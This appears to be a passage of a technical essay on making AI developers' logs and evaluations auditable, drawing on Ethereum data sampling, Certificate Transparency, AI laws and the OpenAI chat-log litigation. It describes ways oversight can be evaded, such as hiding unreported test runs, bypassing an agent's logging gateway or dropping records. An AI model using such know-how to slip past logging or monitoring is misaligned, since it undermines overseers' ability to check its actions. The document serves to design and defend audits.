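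*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes having hardware sign a record each time a public agency's AI model scores a grant application. The record would link the final output to fingerprints of the original document, the text the model received, the model and the scoring rules. Auditors could then confirm that the agency used the model and rules it had declared, without seeing either. Bicakci does not test the design, but mentions earlier work that applies the same idea to AI safety benchmarks.

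For a developer's evaluation, the signed record would cover the model, the test questions, the scoring program and the result. The auditor would not need the weights, and rounding differences would not matter, because the signature covers the original output. But the auditor would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the model the developer offers to customers.

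As Bicakci stresses, attestation doesn't show that a judgment was good. If the scoring program wrongly marks a dangerous answer as safe, the hardware will sign the wrong score. An auditor would have to examine the scoring program separately, and could do so once for all the results it produced.

*Agent Flight Recorder* suggests running the gateway for an agent's tool calls in secure hardware too. An outsider could then check that the gateway was running unmodified software that logs every call, which would make it harder for a developer to bypass the log. The paper leaves this for future work and notes that a stolen signing key or a route around the gateway could still defeat it.

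### Evaluations that nobody reports

Re-running a logged evaluation can confirm that it is genuine, but can't show that the developer ran no others. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in half its attempts, and the developer reports results in sets of five. All five attempts in a set fail about 3% of the time. A developer that ran 100 sets would have a 96% chance of getting at least one such set, and could log it and discard the rest. An auditor who re-ran it with the logged seeds would get the same five failures.

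Secure hardware would not prevent a developer from withholding results, because the developer could obtain 100 signed results and submit only one. If the hardware also numbered its results, a missing number would reveal that the developer had withheld one, but the developer could avoid this by running the unreported tests on a different machine.

An auditor can prevent this kind of selection in one evaluation by choosing the seeds after the developer has committed to the model and the test. The developer would then have to report the results for those seeds, whatever they were. It could still hide a different test that went badly. To find out about that test, the auditor would need a second record of the developer's computing, such as a cloud company's usage records.

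## Random sampling in systems already in use

Two kinds of system already run random checks on a large scale. Some blockchains sample erasure-coded data, and Google's Chrome browser checks whether public logs contain the website certificates their operators promised to record. Chrome's task is closer to an auditor's than the blockchains' is, because an operator can break that promise by leaving a certificate out.

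### Sampling on Ethereum and Celestia

Ethereum began sampling on December 3, 2025, the date scheduled in the Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement* (2025). The Foundation (2026) later confirmed that the upgrade went live that month. The sampling system, PeerDAS, covers blobs, which are 128-kilobyte packets of data from rollups. A rollup processes transactions outside the main chain and posts its data so that others can check the work. Before the upgrade, every node downloaded every blob.

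A Reed-Solomon code extends each blob from a row of 64 cells to a row of 128. A column consists of the cells at one position in every row. Any 64 of the 128 columns are enough to rebuild all the blobs, so hiding part of any blob requires withholding at least 65 columns. Interleaving the blocks of a log has a similar effect. Each cell comes with a proof based on polynomial commitments.

Validators are the participants that vote on new Ethereum blocks. A node without validators stores four columns and downloads another four to check them, according to Consensys, which makes one of the programs that nodes run. *Fulu -- Honest Validator*, part of Ethereum's official specification, requires a node with validators to keep and serve at least eight columns. Nodes with larger stakes keep more, up to all 128. In a block with 14 blobs, eight columns hold 224 kilobytes, an eighth of the original data.

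If 65 of the 128 columns were missing, a node that sampled eight at random would find all eight available about once in 370 tries. This check is far weaker than an auditor's 30 requests, which would miss the withheld data about once in a billion tries, but Ethereum has many nodes sampling. In a network of 10,000 nodes, about 27 would wrongly accept the block and the rest would detect the missing data.

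The nodes don't choose new columns for each block, however. ethPandaOps' *Announcing Live Custody Monitoring for PeerDAS* explains that each node calculates its columns from its identity and stake. A producer that knows a node's identity could release that node's eight columns and withhold most of the others. This could fool a few chosen nodes but not most of the network, because subset soundness limits how many nodes a producer can fool. A lone auditor doesn't have this protection, so it must choose new positions for every check.

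Ethereum's nodes have to serve each column for only about 18 days, which gives anyone who needs a rollup's data time to copy it. But an audit may begin months after an incident, so a developer would have to keep its coded log much longer.

Celestia, a blockchain launched in October 2023 to hold other chains' data, is closer to the original proposal. *TCDA* notes that it uses the square layout of Al-Bassam and colleagues. Celestia's light nodes pick new random positions for each block. The default at launch was 16 positions, which leaves about a 1% chance of missing a gap. It relies on fraud proofs to expose bad encoding.

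### Measurements from the live network

Ethereum increased the load on PeerDAS in steps. When sampling began, each block had a target of 6 blobs and a maximum of 9. The Ethereum Foundation scheduled increases to 10 and 15 for December 9, 2025, and to 14 and 21 for January 7, 2026. According to Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the project's design documents, the January increase was meant to show how the network handled more data rather than to meet demand. *EIP-8138* (Ranjan and Busa, 2026) drafted a third increase but left its size and date blank. In late November 2026, the next full upgrade had no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

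Rollups at first used little of the new capacity. MigaLabs' *Blob Analysis after Fusaka and BPO Updates* found that the median fell from 6 blobs to 4 after the first increase. It also found that the next block failed to appear about 0.5% of the time after blocks with up to 15 blobs, but 14 times in 1,247 (1.1%) after blocks with 16 or more. MigaLabs recommended against further increases until the rate came down. When it repeated the analysis 100 days after the upgrade, the difference had disappeared. A database problem in one of the programs that nodes run had apparently caused it. The network was still carrying far less data than its target, so these results may not hold under a heavy load.

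A monitoring program called dasmon comes closer to an audit by requesting columns that nodes claim to store and checking the responses against the published commitments. According to ethPandaOps, which hosts its results, dasmon concentrates on combinations of block and column it has not yet tested. This covers the network faster than random selection, but an auditor should also recheck pieces it has already tested, because otherwise the developer could safely delete them after the first check.

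Antoine (2026), in *PeerDAS Has Been Live for 8 Months*, found no penalty in Ethereum's public documentation for a node that claims to hold columns and then fails to serve them. Other nodes give it lower priority and get the columns elsewhere. An auditor couldn't get the developer's records from another holder, so it would need a contract or a law that penalized the developer for not answering.

### Simulated delays and failures

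The evidence on what happens when large numbers of Ethereum nodes go offline comes from test networks and simulations. Neither MigaLabs nor ethPandaOps tested this on Ethereum itself.

In *PANDAS*, Pigaglio, Rene and colleagues (2025) designed a faster way to distribute and sample the much larger blocks that Ethereum plans to use. Each block contains 32 megabytes of data, which grows to 140 megabytes with redundancy and proofs. A node has to collect 73 random cells, about 40 kilobytes in all, within four seconds, before validators vote on the block. The researchers ran 1,000 nodes on 80 servers, with simulated worldwide network delays and each node's connection limited to 25 megabits per second.

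All 1,000 nodes finished in time. When the machine that built the block sent out eight copies of each cell, the median node took 0.88 seconds and the slowest took 3.0. Each node exchanged up to 2 megabytes, about 50 times the size of its sample, mainly because it also had to collect the part of the block that it stored for others. With two existing methods of distributing data, 17% and 24% of nodes missed the deadline.

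Pigaglio and colleagues used a simulator for larger networks. At 1,000 nodes, its results closely matched those from the servers. In a simulation of 20,000 nodes, 10% missed the deadline. The researchers then simulated 10,000 nodes and made some of them unresponsive without signaling this to the other nodes.

| Unresponsive nodes | Working nodes that finished within four seconds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
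| 20% | 83% |
| 40% | 74% |
| 60% | 45% |
| 80% | 27% |

The first row conflicts with another passage in the paper, according to which every node in a network of 10,000 finishes on time. The direction of the results is still clear. The errors are false alarms, because a node that runs out of time treats available data as missing. An auditor can avoid most of these by giving the developer a day to answer.

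*TCDA* models permanent loss as well as delay. It tests its design with calculations and simulations at Ethereum's settings, not on a working network. Each node stores only a few coded pieces of its assigned part of a block, so several honest nodes must respond before anyone can recover that part. In a simulation with 2,500 honest nodes, 55% could leave at once and at least three quarters of random requests would still succeed, enough to rebuild the block. When 75% left, some data was permanently lost, but the failure rate settled at 20% after new nodes joined. When about 90% left, the block could not be recovered.

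A rival design that stores full copies recovered even from the 90% loss, because it needed only one surviving copy of each part, but it used between 1.7 and 32 times as much storage per node. For a single AI developer, keeping a second copy of the log in another data center may similarly be a simpler way to protect against accidents than erasure coding, though neither protects against a company that decides to delete everything.

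The model also shows that PeerDAS is vulnerable to fake nodes. Anyone can start an Ethereum node, so an attacker could run hundreds that falsely claim to hold every column. If 2,000 honest nodes hold eight columns each, every column has about 125 honest holders. If 660 fake nodes also claim to hold a column, a node that asks eight of the claimants at random will reach only fakes a quarter of the time, which is the highest failure rate allowed in *TCDA*. Ethereum's nodes rate their peers and can limit connections from the same address, which makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. An auditor dealing with one known company avoids this problem but has no equivalent of the 125 honest holders.

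### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is the system of public logs that Chrome checks. A secure website presents each browser with a certificate in which a company, called a certificate authority, vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked may issue a certificate to an impostor. Site owners can search the public logs for certificates they never requested, but this works only if the logs include every certificate that browsers accept.

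Each log therefore issues a receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp, for every certificate it accepts. Under RFC 6962, the 2013 specification that defined the system, the receipt commits the log to adding the certificate within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The website sends the receipt to browsers along with the certificate. Chrome and Safari require receipts from at least two logs, so an impostor could keep a certificate out of public view only if both logs failed to add it.

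The log also regularly signs a Merkle root of all its entries. Anyone who has a receipt can ask for an inclusion proof, the same kind of Merkle proof a developer would send with a sampled piece. Even in a log of a billion certificates, the proof is less than a kilobyte. If the deadline has passed and the certificate isn't under the log's latest root, the receipt is evidence against the log because the log signed it.

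Chrome checks a small random share of connections against Google's own copies of the logs, because asking a log for an inclusion proof would reveal which website the user had visited. If the user has agreed to share extra security data, Chrome uploads the certificate and its receipts. For other users with Google's Safe Browsing protection, Chrome first sends only the beginning of a fingerprint of the log entry. Google returns all the fingerprints it has that begin the same way, and Chrome uploads the certificate only if none of them matches.

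Random checks of this kind can easily miss an omission that affects few people. Suppose browsers checked one connection in 10,000. If a log left out a certificate that appeared in 30,000 connections, there would be a 95% chance that at least one browser checked it. If an impostor used the certificate for only 100 connections, the chance would be 1%.

Some failures were found in other ways. In November 2016, Google's Aviator log missed its 24-hour deadline for adding certificates. Google disclosed the failure itself and froze the log. In June 2021, a flipped bit corrupted one certificate's fingerprint in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. DigiCert had already signed a root that included the corrupted fingerprint, so the log could never produce a valid inclusion proof for that certificate. Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate monitoring service, noticed that the log's entries did not produce the signed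 root. He could check this because anyone may download the entire log. DigiCert had to stop adding certificates to the log.

### Which conditions a developer's log meets

An AI developer could meet the technical conditions for sampling but not the social ones. Thousands of people run Ethereum nodes, check the same public data and share it with one another, while a developer's log is confidential and may have only one auditor.

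Certificate logs also depend on public data, because Google compares receipts with its own copies and outside monitors recompute the roots. With a private log, an auditor who held a receipt would have to ask the developer for the inclusion proof. This is still a strong test, because once the root is public, the developer can't add a missing record after being asked about it. A valid proof also reveals nothing about other users' records except a few fingerprints. But if the developer doesn't reply, the auditor has no public copy to search for the record.

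The remaining condition is that someone outside the developer holds a receipt for the record. A developer's log can meet this condition for only some of its records, since an internal test may involve no outsider. Customers could keep signed receipts for their requests, like those in Beshane's prototype. A saved reply without a signature is weaker evidence, because the customer could have altered or invented it. Customers also have less incentive than websites to obtain receipts. Websites obtain them because major browsers reject their certificates otherwise, but a customer can use a model's reply without one.

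## What outside auditors of AI developers can see today

As of December 2026, outside auditors see whatever records an AI developer agrees to show them, though courts and regulators can sometimes force the developer to produce more. European and American laws require developers to keep certain logs, publish summaries of their safety work and report serious incidents. None of these laws appears to require a developer to commit cryptographically to its records or to let anyone test whether those records are complete.

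### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act regulates logs most directly. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The supplier must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and give national authorities access on request. It can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The logging duty begins in December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and in August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. A general-purpose chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because it is powerful, so Article 12 will not cover many of the logs that an auditor of a leading developer would want.

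Under the Act, the European Commission relies on requests to oversee developers of general-purpose models. It can demand a model's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. A developer that refuses, or that intentionally or negligently gives an incomplete answer, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. They give developers a strong reason to answer fully, but the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete answer only if it discovers that something is missing.

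California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on what developers publish. It requires developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. When these developers release a new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Violations, including materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, carry penalties of up to $1 million each.

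SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but requires it to keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not require the developer to publish a fingerprint of the full text with the redacted version, though a regulator could use one to confirm years later that the developer had kept the original.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and imposes duties similar to those in California's law on developers of similar size. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the California and New York laws fully cover information security, only partly cover misuse and unintended behavior, and leave out social harms such as addiction to AI.

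Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor working inside a company would be well placed to test whether its logs are complete, but would still need a second record to compare them with.

Voluntary audits may come sooner. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could require the companies to publish a Merkle root of each day's logs, which would take little effort.

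### How much an auditor takes on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor can verify instead of taking the company's word. The costs are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | Logs and similar records | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Limited private information about one system, with written attestations | Cannot detect it |
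| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocates computing | Assumes the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Detailed logs and computing accounts with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Detects most concealment, but not tampering with the monitoring itself |
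| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logging across the company's infrastructure | Aims to detect it, including selective disclosure |

AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice when the paper appeared. Like an AAL-1 audit, METR's investigation at OpenAI was short and relied partly on OpenAI's word. But the investigators also used random sampling to look for gaps, and the paper lists random sampling of logs among its safeguards for the highest levels.

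At AAL-2, an auditor repeats some of the developer's tests. This can expose a developer that ran a test many times and logged only the best result, because new attempts would probably turn out worse. The auditor still assumes that the areas it samples are typical of the rest, so it could miss a training run or test that the developer never mentioned.

AAL-3 addresses such omissions through compute accounting, which tracks what a company's chips were doing. If the logged training runs, tests and customer requests explained only 80% of the chips' working time, the company would have to explain the other 20%. The chips' usage records are a second record of the same activity, but a company that runs its own data centers may write those records too. A highly skeptical party would therefore not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

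Only AAL-4 treats the company as a determined, well-funded cheat. Auditors would check the hardware for tampering, inspect sites without warning and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Several teams would work separately, so deceiving one would not be enough. The paper judged AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026 and suggested it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The equivalent date for AAL-3 was early 2027.

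Auditors could use availability sampling before they reach the upper levels. During an AAL-2 audit, a developer could publish Merkle roots for its erasure-coded logs and answer 30 random requests for each root. The auditor would no longer have to trust that those logs still existed, but would still have to trust that the developer had logged everything.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, and that disputes go to arbitration. This resembles the election auditors' rule of treating a missing ballot as the worst case, except that the company gets a chance to justify its refusal.

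### Access to models and the reasons for limiting it

Much of the outside testing of AI models examines how the models behave, and the testers may never see the developer's logs. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to clarify it.

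At AL1, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its replies, sometimes with its chain of thought, but receive little other information. AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information about how the developer built and tested it. AL3 gives full access to the internals, including the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information. The time evaluators get also varies. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the longest evaluations run for more than 20 working days.

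Even an evaluator with full access to a model (AL3) could not confirm that the developer's records are complete. The evaluator could run new tests, but the model contains no reliable list of the tests the developer has already run. The developer would still choose which internal results to hand over. Charnock and colleagues describe the information evaluators receive as limited and often impossible to verify.

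Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access. Next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator might misuse a version of the model without safety filters, or leak a way around the filters to someone who would misuse it. Evaluators who work for several companies may accidentally pass one company's methods to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and document rooms on the company's premises.

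These reasons apply less strongly to a request for 30 coded pieces. The pieces might contain fragments of private text, but they would reveal almost nothing about a model's design, and answering would take little staff time. Trade secrets would be a weaker reason to refuse this request than to refuse to share the model's weights.

### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A copyright lawsuit shows in unusual detail how a developer hands over logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the court now handles its case together with those of other news organizations. The news organizations wanted ChatGPT conversations to find out how often the chatbot reproduces their articles. Like auditors, they had to judge billions of private records from a selection that the other side prepared, although opponents in court are more hostile than most auditors.

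In a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say they first requested 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected that costs would rise with every added record, and the plaintiffs accepted 20 million as a first step. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), OpenAI drew these at random from the same two years but left out conversations from business and education customers and from companies that use its models through their own software. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample also excluded temporary chats and chats users had deleted.

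The sample was large enough for most purposes. OpenAI (2025) told the court that, by the plaintiffs' account, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations could matter, which is between 200 and 1,200 of the 20 million. If the true figure were 200, random error in the estimate would be about 7%. Sampling 120 million would have cut this to about 3%. The exclusions are a bigger concern, because a larger sample would still leave out business customers and deleted chats.

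OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, arguing that this would invade the privacy of millions of people with no connection to the case. It offered to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs and produce only those. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who oversees the exchange of evidence, rejected OpenAI's offer. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision. Stein noted that the court had limited the number of conversations, that OpenAI was removing identifying details and that a protective order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with the data. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) dates the ruling to January 5, 2026.

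The ruling prevented OpenAI from choosing the conversations. A search for quoted articles could have missed conversations in which ChatGPT had paraphrased or slightly altered an article. OpenAI's first search for METR also left gaps.

Sampling coded pieces would have exposed far less private text than handing over 20 million conversations. Checking thirty pieces can show that OpenAI still has its logs, but someone has to search the conversations to measure how often ChatGPT reproduces articles.

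#### Deleted and replaced conversations

The News Plaintiffs allege that more than a million of the 20 million conversations selected for the sample, about 5%, disappeared before OpenAI produced it, and that OpenAI substituted others. They say OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put this second group at 5% too, but it is 3.7% of the sample. Together, the replacements would make up nearly 9%.

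Replacing lost conversations with random ones does little harm if the lost ones were typical. The plaintiffs argue that they weren't, and that the final sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up news articles online. Nobody can tell from the replacements whether the lost conversations were typical.

The missing conversations closely resemble withheld records, because both sides had agreed on a sample before the conversations went missing. If OpenAI had committed to an erasure-coded copy of the sample on the day of the agreement, it could have rebuilt the lost 5% from the remaining pieces, and random requests would have revealed any loss too large to repair. Even without coding, a check of 60 conversations chosen at random from the sample would probably have revealed that some were missing.

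The plaintiffs also allege much larger deletions outside the sample. They say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and compressed tens of billions more in a way that made them unsearchable. A May 2025 order in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The plaintiffs say the deletions continued. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI objects that it had to retain chats that users had chosen to delete, and says it fought the demand and restored users' control.

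Sampling could have detected these deletions only if OpenAI had committed to its logs before making them.

Erasure coding would also have made lawful deletion harder, because the remaining pieces could restore a deleted conversation. OpenAI would have had to encrypt each conversation with a separate key before coding the log, then destroy that key when the user asked for deletion. An auditor would still find every piece in place, but nobody could read the deleted conversation. To preserve evidence, a court would then have to order OpenAI to keep the keys.

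#### Redactions and a separate store of logs

OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, an average of over 1,200 for each of the 15.4 million conversations that Wang mentioned at a hearing. Wang called the data "unusable". A week before the deadline for gathering evidence, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions, though the News Plaintiffs say it still obscured their names and web addresses.

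These records were present but partly unreadable. If OpenAI had committed to the redacted files, every random request would have succeeded. If it had committed to the originals, the redacted text would not have matched the root, even where a redaction protected someone's name. A person or another trusted system would have to see the original text to tell justified redactions from excessive ones.

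The plaintiffs later learned of another store of logs. They say that OpenAI had assembled 78 million conversations with identifying details removed by June 2023, but told the court that preparing even 20 million would be slow and expensive. OpenAI replied that these were copies from the same body of data as the sample. In March 2026, Wang ordered it to produce the 78 million and a further 10 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these conversations predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, so they could be more revealing than later ones.

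In May 2026, OpenAI told the plaintiffs that the larger set had been available on an inspection computer for over a year. The plaintiffs accuse it of burying the data there. Either way, sampling would not have helped, because OpenAI could have answered every request for that file without the plaintiffs knowing what it contained. They needed a signed inventory describing each of OpenAI's stores of logs.

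#### What the plaintiffs want the court to assume

In their July 2026 motion, the plaintiffs ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that complete logs would have shown ChatGPT substantially and systematically reproducing their articles. The second request is a legal version of the worst-case rule, which courts apply more cautiously than election auditors do. Under the federal rules on lost electronic evidence, a judge may presume that the evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it only after finding that the party intended to keep it from its opponent. Without that finding, the judge can order only what is necessary to repair the harm.

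Caution makes sense because the conversations at issue are rare. If the court counted each of the roughly 1.7 million replaced conversations as a reproduced article, the total would be more than 1,400 times the largest number that OpenAI says could matter. A signed commitment would help show what OpenAI lost and when, but not whether it meant to hide anything.

OpenAI disputes the motion and accuses the news organizations of seeking an "end run around proving their case," according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also defends the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it spent producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues the plaintiffs have mischaracterized events and built their case on routine practices. The March order appears to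 be the latest ruling on access to the logs, and the request for sanctions seems undecided.

### Test scores that developers chose not to publish

A developer that publishes only some of its test results can mislead people even when every published score is genuine. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies and the votes determine each model's score. Some developers could test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

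Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, even if all the versions are equally good. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest of 27 scores would be about 20 points too high on average. This inflation would shrink if the site discarded the old votes and collected new ones after the developer chose a version.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed parts of the analysis. It said its policy on testing unreleased models was public and any developer could submit more models. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't try. Meta said it experiments with many custom versions. Developers have an ordinary reason to test unreleased versions in private, but readers who see only the best score can't correct for the number of attempts.

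Meta did not publish the other scores, but an auditor would not call them withheld or omitted, because Meta had made no commitment that covered them and nobody with a right to see them had asked and been refused. If Meta had committed only to the score it published, coded sampling would have found nothing missing. Sampling could have confirmed that Meta still had all 27 results if it had committed to them, but readers would have learned the number of tests only if the commitment also stated it.

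LMArena was better placed to expose the selection because it collected the votes itself and so had its own record of every private test. It could publish how many versions each developer had tested without revealing the versions' names or scores. A developer's internal safety tests usually have no outside host to keep such a record.

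## A worked audit of one month of logs

This example is hypothetical and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A developer logs a billion interactions in 30 days, each a user's request and the model's reply. At 10 kilobytes each, they fill 10 terabytes. A large company's log could be much bigger. OpenAI retains tens of billions of ChatGPT logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

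The auditor needs separate tests to learn whether the developer still has the log, whether its records are true and whether any records are missing.

### Testing whether the log still exists

The developer closes a block about every 43 minutes, which makes 1,000 blocks in 30 days. If traffic is steady, each block holds a million interactions, or 10 gigabytes. Closing blocks at fixed times gives the developer little chance to remove an embarrassing record before committing to it, and makes a skipped block obvious.

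The developer encrypts the records, cuts the block into 10,000 one-megabyte pieces, and uses a Reed-Solomon code to double them to 20,000. It also prepares a proof that the coding is correct. One-kilobyte pieces would shrink the auditor's download from 30 gigabytes to about 54 megabytes, but each block would have 20 million pieces. With only 20,000 pieces, the code can use a finite field of 65,536 elements, whose values fit in two bytes and are quick to compute with.

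Next, the developer computes a Merkle root for the 20,000 pieces. The fingerprint of each original piece can be the root of a small tree over the 100 records inside it. The developer can then prove that a particular record is in the block by sending about 700 bytes of fingerprints instead of a megabyte.

The developer deposits the root with an outside party, such as a regulator, along with the block's number, its start and end times and its record count. The outside party signs and dates the deposit. The month's 1,000 roots take up only 32 kilobytes.

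After the month ends, a public randomness service publishes an unpredictable number, and an agreed formula turns it into 30 positions in each block. Deriving the positions from the Merkle root alone would be unsafe, because a developer could make trivial changes to a block until all 30 positions fell in the half of the pieces it planned to keep. That would take about a billion attempts, which is feasible on a computer.

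The developer has 24 hours to send the 30,000 pieces. They add up to 30 gigabytes, or 0.3% of the original log, so a connection of about 3 megabits per second is enough. If a disk has failed, the developer can use that time to rebuild a missing piece from others in the same block.

If a block could not be rebuilt, the chance of all 30 requests for it succeeding would be about one in a billion, so a developer that passes almost certainly still had every block. But the developer is the log's only custodian and could still refuse to release the rest, leaving the auditor with only 30 of the 10,000 pieces needed to rebuild each block.

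### Reading records to find false ones

To look for false records, the auditor reads 3,000 interactions chosen at random. If a million records (0.1% of the log) are false, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1,000 are false, the chance is 0.3%.

The auditor can run this test on the pieces it has already downloaded. About 15,000 of them are original pieces, each containing 100 encrypted records. The auditor can use the public random number to choose 3,000 of these pieces and one record from each, then ask the developer for the keys to those records.

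The 3,000 records contain only 30 megabytes of text, but a person would need about 350 hours to read them. AI models could do much of the reading, and the auditor could re-run the developer's model to check the logged replies.

The 95% figure assumes that the auditor recognizes every false record they read. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* shows how much an automated search can miss even when the target is simple. A keyword search of over 200,000 documents found 79% of those about a common soil bacterium but only 57% of those about influenza. If an auditor recognized only 57% of false records, they would need to read about 5,300 records to keep the 95% chance, and a carefully falsified record would probably be harder to spot than a document about influenza.

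### Checking receipts to find dropped records

Neither test can reveal an interaction that the developer dropped before committing to the block. To detect such an omission, the auditor needs receipts like those that certificate logs issue. The developer could sign a receipt for each reply, with a fingerprint of the interaction and a promise to include the interaction in the current block. Customers, or a gateway that carries their requests, would keep the receipts.

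Suppose the auditor collects receipts for a random 0.1% of interactions, or one million, and asks the developer to prove that each of these is in the log. The proofs total about 0.7 gigabytes. Each dropped record has a 99.9% chance of falling outside the sample, so the audit is less likely to miss them all as the developer drops more records.

| Records dropped | Chance that the check finds none of them |
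|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

These figures hold only if every interaction has a receipt and the developer cannot predict which receipts the auditor will check. If only some customers kept receipts and the developer knew which, it could safely drop the other customers' records. In *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, Stark and Thompson (2020) warn of a similar problem with Chrome's checks of certificate receipts, where an attacker could identify users whose browsers take part and avoid them, or block a browser's reports from reaching Google. The developer should therefore issue receipts to everyone, and customers should be able to send them straight to the auditor.

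Chrome's experience also suggests that a low sampling rate can catch some omissions. In Lehmkuhl's *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (2024), a Chrome engineer says that checking 1 in 10,000 has exposed certificates missing from the public logs. Another thinks the checks help find accidental failures but don't work against a targeted attack. Lehmkuhl, a researcher at MIT, suggests checking rarely visited websites more often. Raising the rate to 1 in 2,500 for the least popular 5% of visits would quadruple the checks on those visits and add only about 15% to the total. An auditor could similarly check a larger share of the receipts from small customers, or from the day of an incident.

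Further experimental evidence supports this kind of comparison. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that approves or refuses AI agents' actions and logs each decision in a hash chain. The client kept its own list of the answers it received. When the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk, crashes erased seven decisions across five runs, at least one in each. Every hash chain still passed verification, but comparing the chains with the client's list revealed the losses.

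When the system instead waited for the disk before answering, the log contained every answer it gave in 70 runs, which covered 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests. However, 287 requests left a log entry although the client never got an answer. In the worked audit, a log entry without a matching receipt would therefore be weak evidence that the developer had invented it.

Waiting on disk writes limits how fast a chain can record decisions. On the one laptop Shaw used, a single customer's chain could handle about 58 decisions per second with acceptable delays. The developer in this example averages 386 interactions per second, so it would need faster equipment, several chains or batched writes.

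#### Receipts from the services an agent uses

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a system in which each outside service an AI agent uses signs a receipt for the agent's request, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge the signature. Each receipt is 467 bytes, and the owner's computer can check one in about 0.28 milliseconds, so checking a million would take under five minutes.

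Valid receipts don't prove that none are missing. Figuera notes that a log operator could return ten receipts when there are twenty, and each of the ten would pass every check. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt at all. Services also have little reason to issue receipts, and none had adopted the system when Figuera wrote.

If the developer owned the agent, as in an internal test, an auditor would need the developer's key to read the receipts. The auditor could still count them without it, because each receipt publicly shows which service signed it and includes a reference to the access token the agent used.

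### Reporting the results separately

An auditor shouldn't combine the results of these tests into a single confidence level, because each test measures the chance of missing a different kind of concealment.

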